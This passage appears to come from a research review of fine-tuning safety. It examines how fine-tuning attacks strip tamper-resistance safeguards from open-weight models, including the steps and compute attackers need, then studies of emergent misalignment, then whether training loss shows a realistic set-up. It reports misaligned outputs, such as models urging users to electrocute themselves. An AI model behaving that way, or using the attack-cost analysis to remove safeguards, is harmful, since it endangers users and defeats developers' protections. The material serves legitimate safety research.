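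O'Brien and colleagues tested a different kind of safeguard. They removed texts related to dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, so the models never learned the material. These models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text didn't undo this safeguard either, although it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, one of those later defences.

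O'Brien and colleagues ran long attacks that varied little. Two used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA, all at the same learning rate. That rate is a common default for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA, so the LoRA attacks may have been weak. The researchers write that they tried to make their attacks as strong as possible and that such tests can only give a lower bound on the worst case.

A later study disputes their explanation for the resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote the released models' weights in a form that gives the same outputs but responds differently to training. They compared accuracy after a short attack of 293 updates, averaged over three seeds:

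| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the apparent resistance is an artefact of how the weights are written. The results for the training questions fit that conclusion, but a model can learn those by heart. On held-out questions, rewriting the weights closed only about 60% of the gap:

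$$\frac{54.0 - 45.3}{60.0 - 45.3} \approx 0.59.$$

The remaining difference could be noise, since the rewritten model's results had a standard deviation of five points. An attack of 293 updates is also too short to show whether the filtered models would lose their advantage over 10,000 steps. But it does show that a defence can look stronger or weaker because of a choice that has no effect on how the model behaves at release.

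### Can a breakable safeguard still be useful?

A safeguard that fails in the worst case may still make an attack take more effort. Qi and colleagues accept this and ask developers to say whether they claim to stop attacks or only to make them harder. The second claim is easier to support, but developers need to measure how much more effort an attack takes than it would on an undefended model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data and also suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model with filtering alone. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), the attacker tries four learning rates. Training diverged at the highest rate, which alone could reflect the same kind of instability that made TAR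 look strong. But the locked model also kept a higher loss than the ordinary one at the attacker's best rate, which is better evidence that the lock hinders fine-tuning.

Whether needing more computing power deters an attacker depends on how much the attack needed before. The long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while pretraining one of the models took about 15,600. A safeguard that multiplied the attack's computing needs by 20 would raise them to 680 processor-hours, only about 4% of what pretraining took. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and that good data may be harder to get than computing power. Creating WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000. A safeguard that forces an attacker to find more data could therefore be more useful than one that only forces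 them to run more steps.

Defences that work by slowing down training also have a theoretical limit. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of these defences by making the model larger, and that the resources needed grow only linearly with the model's size. They still see a use for such defences against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around them.

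The evidence on protecting ordinary users is limited but somewhat more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues found that a defence called CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it did almost nothing against malicious attacks. They also tuned the hyperparameters of another defence, Booster, against a weakened attack with few steps and mostly harmless data. Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but it only lowered it to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 for every version they tried.

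These numbers don't yet measure how much a typical user would benefit. The harmless training data was book excerpts, which few people would use to build a customer-service assistant, and the search kept the most harmful configuration it found.

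## Is emergent misalignment a product of the training settings?

Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, is only partly a product of the training settings. The learning rate and the length of training affect how strong it is and when it appears, but researchers have produced it with ordinary and even gentle settings. The training data seems to matter more, and the commonly used datasets are atypical in ways that limit what researchers can conclude from the experiments.

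### The original finding and smaller versions of it

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

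The misalignment rate depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in smaller open-weight models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce it. These datasets misalign ordinary chat models, which insecure code often fails to do. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming.

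The settings in this literature are fairly gentle. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, followed the rank-1 set-up with $\alpha = 256$ and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Domingues and colleagues used rank 32, $\alpha = 64$, rank-stabilised scaling and a rate of $10^{-5}$ for one epoch. The expected first updates to each adapted matrix are proportional to

$$256 \times 2 \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.0051 \quad \text{and} \quad 64\sqrt{32} \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.0036.$$

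The corresponding figure for the best LoRA learning rate in the Baseten sweep is 0.032, six to nine times as large. A company that tuned its adapter on validation data would probably train more aggressively than these researchers did.

Domingues and colleagues also provide good evidence that the settings alone don't produce emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same configuration and seed. These control models showed almost no misalignment. The study used only one seed, so its comparisons between individual models are less certain, but one unlucky seed can't explain a difference that holds across so many pairs.

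### Does stopping early prevent it?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment and extended it to 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters with rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$ for one epoch on 5,400 examples, which took 43 updates at a batch size of 128. For each of two seeds, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code (one model lacks results for the second seed).

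Each model then completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code model's completions scored significantly worse than those of its secure-code counterpart.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, though less than in the original study. On the eight original questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code version. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with only the second seed. A study that used a single seed would have found the effect in 2 of 12 models with the first seed or 5 of 11 with the second.

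For each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap between the twins. They then measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had gained by that point.

| Model | Seed | Final gap (points) | Latest step without a significant gap | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
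| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | first | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The researchers conclude that models usually learn the task first and become misaligned later, if training continues.

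OpenAI's service doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap between the twins shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. However, the paper's replication table lists the original gap as 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 points on the ten-point scale and would make the reduction only 58%. Either way, the lower rate reduced the effect considerably but did not remove it, and the researchers tried only one lower rate.

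### Is one epoch too much training?

One epoch is an ordinary length of training, although the word "overtrained" suggests that the researchers trained for longer than a sensible practitioner would. Hugging Face's trainers default to three epochs. With that setting and the default batch size on a single processor, 5,400 examples would take 2,025 updates instead of 43. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss was lowest at about two epochs, so a user who relied on it to decide when to stop might well train past the point where these models became misaligned.

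The learning rates are harder to judge because Schreiber and Goldstein set them for each model with "established scaling heuristics" and don't report the values. If the rates were high, 43 updates could have changed the models a great deal.

An effect can be avoidable and still representative of practice. Someone who trains for one epoch and never tests for misalignment has no reason to stop at step 8. GPT-4o's default learning rate may be much higher than this task needs, but customers who don't change it will still train with it. The early-stopping results suggest how to avoid the problem, but they don't show that the original experiments used unusual settings.

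"Overtrained" is also a poor description of the results on medical data. When the researchers fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and they did so much earlier. For 11 models, the latest checkpoint without a significant gap came after 4% to 72% of the total fall in training loss (39% on average). The twelfth had no such checkpoint. Stopping early did not avoid misalignment in any of the models while keeping 90% of the learning.

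Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and their test. Reckless medical advice directly teaches the model to disregard people's safety, which the test measures, while insecure code is only indirectly connected to it. This explanation is plausible, and it means some of the medical effect may not be strictly emergent. But the argument for early stopping then rests largely on the results for insecure code, while many later studies use advice datasets.

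The dataset can matter a lot, as results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show. Fine-tuning on insecure code had no significant effect with either seed. After one epoch of training on incorrect financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). The two studies used different tests and training settings, so the dataset may not account for the whole difference.

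### Does "no significant difference" mean that a model is safe?

A gap can fail to reach significance because it is small or because the test has too little data. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's run with the first seed finished with a gap of 1.34 points, larger than either of Qwen3-235B's gaps, but it did not count as misaligned because its p-value was 0.205.

With all 720 completions from each twin, a gap of that size would have been significant however much the scores varied. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 10 can't be much more than 5, so the standard error of the gap would have been at most about

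$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{720} + \frac{5^2}{720}} \approx 0.26.$$

The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.06. If the researchers ran the test on individual completions, at least one of the twins must have had fewer than 50 usable ones. This may be because they excluded completions that contained reasoning about code.

The stopping points have the same weakness. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the final gap of 2.29 points had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.89. If the test was equally noisy at step 36, a gap of up to $1.96 \times 0.89 \approx 1.7$ points would have counted as "no significant difference", yet Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with smaller gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. A more convincing test would show that the largest gap compatible with the data is too small to matter.

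Choosing the stopping point in advance would also be difficult. The researchers found it by working backwards from the end of each run, using the alignment scores of both twins. A company that doesn't know its data is bad won't have a corrected copy of the dataset to train a twin on. A fixed rule would not have worked well either, since stopping at step 24 would have been too late for three of the seven runs, all from the two models that were affected with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the latest acceptable step was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other.

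A plateau in task performance might be a more practical signal to stop training, since most of the affected models had nearly finished learning the task by their stopping points. Schreiber and Goldstein did not test this.

They tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it, by giving models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). For Qwen3-235B, early stopping seems to have hidden the problem, which a test with neutral prompts would have missed. Across three hostile prompts, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code version.

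### Longer training and other schedules

Training length varies a good deal in other studies. Africa and Mani used two epochs to create emergent misalignment in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and seven epochs at a lower learning rate for 70-billion-parameter models.

The length of training can decide whether a defence appears to work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to prevent emergent misalignment by restricting what changes inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find 20 features that could cause or suppress misaligned answers. They then fine-tuned with the loss

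$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{block}},$$

where $L_{\text{block}}$ penalises changes in those features, but only in the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A very strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8% after one epoch of training on bad financial advice, though 12% of answers became incoherent. A weaker penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six datasets, with little loss of quality. But misalignment returned when training continued. One model trained for two epochs with $\lambda = 3{,}000$ gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

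The longer runs also used a different learning-rate schedule. The one-epoch runs started at $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and decayed linearly to zero, while the longer ones stayed at $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$. Both schedules have the same average rate over the first epoch, so the amount of training in it is similar, but the longer runs never had the small final updates that come with decay. A two-epoch run with decay might have ended with less misalignment. The change of schedule can't explain all of the returning misalignment, because it rose gradually within runs whose learning rate was constant.

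Ustaomeroglu and Qu think that misalignment returned because the model began using other features that the penalty didn't cover. They repeated their search on a model in which misalignment had returned and found new features that could produce it. Blocking these together with the original features kept misalignment lower.

Changing only the learning-rate schedule made little difference to alignment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with cosine decay, cosine decay with restarts, and cyclic schedules in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. None produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower training loss. Some seemed to when tested on few questions, but the largest such difference fell from 14.4 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful topics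 to 1.5 points on all 320 questions.

### Realignment and the length of answers

Researchers have also reported that a small amount of good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment and appeared to make the model immune, since it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

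The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. They conclude that the apparently rapid realignment was largely an artefact of the difference in answer length, but the results they describe most clearly are about how long realignment lasts, not how fast it happens.

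No hyperparameter had changed, so a sweep over learning rates would not have found the error. The title *An Emergent Mirage* also overstates what the experiments show. Emergent misalignment appeared with both the rank-1 and the rank-32 adapters, and Rao and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't imply it is absent. They mainly studied one model and one dataset.

Training on good answers does seem to realign misaligned models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They misaligned models on one dataset and then trained them on good answers from another. Good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero. This is consistent with the length-matched result,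 because a model can recover and still be vulnerable to further bad training.

### How unusual is the data?

The form of the training data affects the outcome even when its content stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets to present the same material as either advice or code. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. They also found that a fine-tuned model gave worse answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. This may partly explain why advice datasets have stronger effects than insecure code, since the usual test questions look more like requests for advice. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks.

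A forum post, *Narrow finetuning is different*, raises a broader concern about experiments that train on one very specific kind of data. Its authors give three reasons why the results may not carry over to the way AI companies train their main models:

- The loss covers only the narrow data, so nothing in training corrects strange behaviour elsewhere. The post lists emergent misalignment as an example.
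- A concept that appears in every example can become too prominent in the model's internal representations and influence unrelated answers.
- What the model learns may be fragile and disappear when the context changes.

One author had used narrow fine-tuning to give models false beliefs, and found that the models brought up the false facts in barely related conversations. Mixing generic text into the fine-tuning documents made the facts less prominent, although the models still believed them.

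In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured the traces that fine-tuning left in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them with emergent misalignment. They gave each model unrelated text, before and after fine-tuning, and compared its internal activity on the first few words. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training left few or no detectable traces.

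Mixing in other data should help because it adds a cost for changing the model's general behaviour. If a share $m$ of the training tokens comes from ordinary data, the loss becomes

$$L = (1-m)\,L_{\text{narrow}} + m\,L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

When $m = 0$, training does not penalize a change that makes every ordinary answer worse, as long as it helps on the narrow data, but a larger $m$ means the same change raises the second term.

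Minder and colleagues found that mixing other data into the training set greatly reduced the traces in models with false beliefs, though it sometimes weakened the beliefs too. They then added ordinary chat data to the medical, financial and sports datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The traces became weaker but did not disappear, and the misalignment fell slightly at most. The choice of dataset affected misalignment much more than mixing did. The post had suggested this kind of experiment, and the result makes it unlikely that emergent misalignment depends on training with only bad examples.

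The post also acknowledges that some real fine-tuning is narrow, including fine-tuning by OpenAI's customers. Each customer dataset in the Baseten sweep, for example, covers a single business task. One reader argued in a reply that every method of training language models except pretraining is narrow, and that the same problems appear in the leading companies' models. Another answered that narrowness is a matter of degree, because researchers' datasets are even narrower.

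Among ordinary customers, narrow datasets like these are less unusual than datasets whose answers are nearly all deliberately bad. To get closer to naturally occurring data, Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions and answers that people had written on a public forum. They trained models on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers. Both sets of answers caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted ones caused more. The result for the upvoted answers suggests that some of the damage can come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from bad examples. It conflicts with the results of Domingues and colleagues, whose controls were nearly harmless.

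## Is a converged training loss enough to show that a set-up is realistic?

A converged training loss does not show that a set-up is realistic. It means only that training did not fail outright, and so many configurations converge that convergence is weak evidence that people use any particular one.

Researchers nevertheless offer it as evidence, as Gloaguen and colleagues did for their simulated user. Written out, the argument runs:

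1. The training loss fell and then levelled off.
2. So the model learned the data.
3. So the run resembles one that a real user would carry out.

A falling loss strongly suggests that the model learned something from the data, although it may have memorised the examples. It is poor evidence that the set-up is realistic, because the loss depends on the model, the data and the settings, not on how common those settings are in practice.

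### What a plateau rules out

Loss curves make failed runs easy to spot. In the Baseten sweep, 38 runs never improved on the original model, and another 24 ended well above their own lowest validation loss, again all at the highest learning rate. Safety measurements from such runs would describe a broken model, and readers could see the problem in a published curve. The loss spike that made TAR look robust is a similar case.

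A curve can also level off because the learning rate has run out. Suppose that every step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its learning rate, so that the model would go on learning at the same speed if the rate stayed constant. With linear decay to zero, the last fraction $f$ of the steps then contributes

$$\frac{\int_{1-f}^{1}(1-s)\,ds}{\int_0^1 (1-s)\,ds} = f^2$$

of the total fall in loss. The last tenth of the run contributes 1%, and with cosine decay only about 0.2%. The curve flattens although the model still has plenty to learn.

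This seems to happen in real runs, if only slightly. It would explain why O'Neill and colleagues found that a constant learning rate beat cosine decay by an average of 0.0175 nats at $10^{-4}$, which is low for LoRA. The runs with decay could therefore have achieved a lower loss in the same number of steps. Gloaguen and colleagues used linear decay in their main runs, which would have flattened the end of their curves whether or not the runs had converged.

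### Equal losses, different models

Even at the minimum loss, many different sets of weights are possible. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this for pretraining in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models until their loss was close to it. They then tested how well each model's internal representations could be used to classify parts of a sentence's structure.

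The researchers trained one model normally with AdamW and another with an additional objective designed to harm later performance without raising the loss. For comparison, they tested a "look-up table" that contained the correct probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
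| Look-up table | 3.196 (the minimum) | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table had the best possible loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. In ordinary training, accuracy kept rising after the loss had converged, so two checkpoints from the flat part of the same loss curve could differ in quality.

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness, which they measure with the trace of the Hessian $H$, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. In another comparison at equal loss, the trace was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the spoiled one. They also prove that plain gradient descent tends to move towards flatter places once it has reached the minimum. Individual batches still give non-zero gradients there, so the weights keep jittering, and the jitter slowly pushes them along the valley floor. After $k$ further steps with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the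 movement is roughly

$$-\frac{k\,\eta^2}{4B}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where the gradient is taken along the valley floor. Dividing the learning rate by ten reduces this movement a hundredfold, or tenfold if the run takes ten times as many steps to compensate. The loss stays the same throughout. In this theory, then, the learning rate and batch size help to determine which solution a run reaches, and the loss curve doesn't reveal it.

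The theory assumes plain gradient descent, very small steps and a model that has already reached the minimum. Fine-tuning for a few hundred steps with AdamW matches none of these assumptions well. The artificial text is also far simpler than real text, and the gap in the table comes from an objective that people would only use deliberately. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a less contrived case, in which stronger weight decay raised a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than it did with weaker decay.

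O'Neill and colleagues looked for the same effect in fine-tuning. Once they had taken the loss into account, flatness did not reliably help to rank runs by task quality, but it was correlated with how much general ability the models kept. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each of their four datasets with AdamW and with Muon, tuning the learning rate for both. The final validation losses differed by at most 0.012 nats, and the task scores were similar. But on all four datasets, the models trained with Muon, which had reached flatter minima, scored higher on IFEval, a test of following general instructions, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

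That comparison has only one checkpoint per optimiser and dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction still matters for safety research because refusing harmful requests, like following general instructions, is an ability that most fine-tuning data doesn't exercise. Two runs with the same loss and task score could therefore produce models that differ in how often they still refuse harmful requests, although O'Neill and colleagues did not test refusals.

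### Two runs with the same training loss

Fine-tuning set-ups can differ in ways that a training curve doesn't show. In an invented example, a company has 8,000 customer-service dialogues, and researchers imitate its fine-tuning in two ways. Run A makes one pass through all 8,000. Run B makes eight passes through 1,000 of them, at a lower learning rate. With a batch size of 8, both take 1,000 steps.

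| | Before fine-tuning | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Validation loss | 1.50 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Customer questions answered correctly | 55% | 81% | 66% |
| General instructions followed | 78% | 71% | 48% |

Both training curves fall from 1.50 to 0.60 and flatten. In run A, nearly all of the improvement carries over to new dialogues:

$$\frac{1.50 - 0.62}{1.50 - 0.60} \approx 98\%.$$

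In run B, the figure is $(1.50 - 1.10)/0.90 \approx 44\%$, and the rest is memorisation. The company would deploy the model from run A. If the model from run B also answered many more harmful requests, that would be a true finding about a model the company would probably have rejected.

Training software computes the loss on each batch before the model updates on it. During the first pass over the data, the training loss is therefore close to a validation loss. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on the same examples, so the loss partly reflects memorization. Convergence is therefore stronger evidence of a realistic set-up for single-epoch runs than for longer ones, such as Gloaguen and colleagues' main run on CodeAlpaca, which lasted about three epochs.

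Real models also memorise this way. In *FictionalQA* (2025), the strongest models trained repeatedly on invented documents could eventually reproduce the documents' endings word for word, while the loss on held-out documents fell and then rose.

### Validation loss can mislead too

A validation curve would have exposed the problem in the invented example, but O'Neill and colleagues' epoch study shows that validation loss can also mislead. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a separate run and a full schedule for each length. In every case, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Yet the task score, which a judge model assigned using the customer's own criteria, held steady or rose through eight epochs.

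A user who stopped at the lowest validation loss would train for about two epochs, while one who looked only at the task score might train for eight. Both rules are sensible, but they would produce different models, because general instruction-following often declined between the second and eighth epochs. For Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on the support dataset, the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

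The task score may overstate the quality of the longer runs, because a model that imitates the training answers too closely could still pass the evaluation that shaped those answers. But *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which test accuracy holds steady while the loss on test examples climbs quickly. These models became less robust, did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data and were less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

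Two runs can also end with nearly equal validation losses but very different benchmark scores. O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run with a constant learning rate instead of decay. The final validation losses were 0.13 and 0.14, but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. This is a single pair of runs, so it shows only that such a gap is possible.

### Where loss is a good guide

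Loss predicts task quality fairly well when the model, dataset and training method stay the same. O'Neill and colleagues scored 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that differed in learning rate and batch size. For each combination of model and method, they put the datasets on a common scale and calculated the rank correlation between held-out loss and task score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better score. The correlations ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model.

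The relationship is weakest among runs with similar losses. For full fine-tuning of Qwen on two of the datasets, where losses were similar, the correlation was slightly positive (0.13). Loss seems more useful for separating bad configurations from good ones than for choosing among the good ones.

Evidence from checkpoints within a single run fits this. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs, most of them on mathematics, in which the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave, on average, 0.76 points less accuracy than keeping the last one. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, with a larger validation set of 1,024 questions, choosing by loss was still 0.96 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.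 Choosing by answer accuracy did better than choosing by loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

Training losses are not directly comparable across datasets or model families. In the Baseten sweep, datasets with more tokens to learn ended with a higher loss per token, whatever the loss had been before training. A fixed target, such as the training loss of 1.3 at which Pandey and colleagues stopped every run, therefore represents different amounts of learning on different data. Model families also split text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 100 nats on a text, but one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Before fine-tuning, the Llama models in the sweep had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but the judges rated the Llama answers lower.

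A low loss also doesn't show that fine-tuning was worthwhile. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails*, Pande, Kumar and Damle (2025) fine-tuned a small search model in four ways, with ordinary settings (AdamW, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and three to five epochs).

| Version | Final training loss | Search quality (MRR@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.303 |
| Full fine-tuning, random wrong answers | 0.79 | 0.262 |
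| LoRA, random wrong answers | 1.42 | 0.256 |
| Full fine-tuning, difficult wrong answers | 2.26 | 0.254 |
| LoRA, difficult wrong answers | 3.10 | 0.205 |

MRR@10 is higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results. Ranking the four fine-tuned versions by loss gives the same order as ranking them by MRR@10, but all four are worse than the original model. The version with the lowest loss had a smooth training curve and still lost 13.5% of its search quality. Pande and colleagues attribute the decline to the original model's earlier training, which included over nine million examples from the same source.

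The loss values need some caution. The paper's formula can't give a loss above 2.2, so the two highest values must come from a different calculation or scale. The fall in search quality doesn't depend on the loss values. A search model is also very different from a chatbot. A closer parallel is the fall in programming scores after Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code.

A loss averaged over all tokens or actions can also hide differences between skills. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, Chandok and Park (2026) trained models to imitate the clicks of simulated annotators. At equal training loss, smaller models were slightly better at decisions such as when to undo a mistake, but no better or worse at placing markers.

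### Loss and emergent misalignment

The best evidence that training loss can predict a safety outcome comes from emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that, in most cases, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the loss as the loss fell. If $S$ is the alignment score and $L$ the training loss, the relationship is

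$$S \approx a + b \ln L$$

for some positive $b$. Each halving of the loss then costs the same number of points, $b \ln 2$. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 does as much damage as a fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which looks half as large on an ordinary plot, or one from 0.25 to 0.125, which may look like a plateau. Researchers who stop reading the curve where it appears to flatten could miss much of the change. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models trained on insecure code became misaligned only after learning most of the task.

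To compare learning-rate schedules, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which run A had a lower training loss than run B and also a higher alignment score. Their Max Score Difference is the largest gap among such pairs:

$$D = \max_{A,B\,:\,L_A < L_B} (S_A - S_B).$$

Suppose three runs have losses of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, and alignment scores of 40, 44 and 35. The second run has a lower loss than the first and scores four points higher. In every other pair, the run with the lower loss has the lower score, so $D = 4$. A large $D$ would suggest that some schedule leads to a different and safer solution.

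Because $D$ is the maximum over pairs, noise in the scores tends to make it too high. This helps to explain why the apparent advantages of some schedules shrank when the researchers used more questions. On everyday user questions, for example, the gap in harmlessness scores fell from 18.8 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200. Sampling noise would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{200/24} \approx 2.9$, but the gap shrank by a factor of 4.6. One possible reason is that lower loss goes with worse alignment, so a pair counts only if noise outweighs that difference.

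These results support using training loss to measure how much of a harmful dataset a model has absorbed, but they don't show that loss alone determines alignment. The schedule experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and used only LoRA. The published example curves use two peak learning rates, $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and the cyclic schedules that shared a peak rate had very similar losses. Some of the correlation between loss and alignment may therefore reflect the difference between the two rates. Since every run used the same risky financial advice, the result is also weak evidence about harmless data, where a falling loss need not mean that the model is learning anything bad.

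### Nearly every configuration passes

A converged training loss isn't strong evidence that a set-up is realistic, because the Baseten sweep suggests that unrealistic configurations often converge too. Of its 1,008 planned runs, 946 improved on the original model and stayed near their lowest validation loss. These included every LoRA run with a learning rate between $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ and every full fine-tuning run with one between $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, both 33-fold ranges.

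Bayes' rule shows how little such a test can add. Let $P$ mean that a configuration is typical of practice and $C$ that its loss converges:

$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid C)}{\Pr(\text{not } P \mid C)} = \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(\text{not } P)} \times \frac{\Pr(C \mid P)}{\Pr(C \mid \text{not } P)}.$$

If typical configurations always converge and untypical ones converge 94% of the time, the last factor is about 1.07. A reader who thought a set-up was 50% likely to be typical would raise that to about 52% on learning that the loss converged. The 94% is a rough guide because it comes from a grid of plausible settings, and more extreme ones would fail more often. But safety papers also tend to use plausible settings, and the doubt is usually about which of several plausible learning rates people use in practice.

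### What to report a loss curve for

A paper should include a loss curve as evidence that the run trained properly and as a measure of how much the model learned. To judge both, readers need the loss before training, the training and validation curves on the same axes, and the learning-rate schedule. A logarithmic scale helps show late changes. The paper should also state which tokens count towards the loss.

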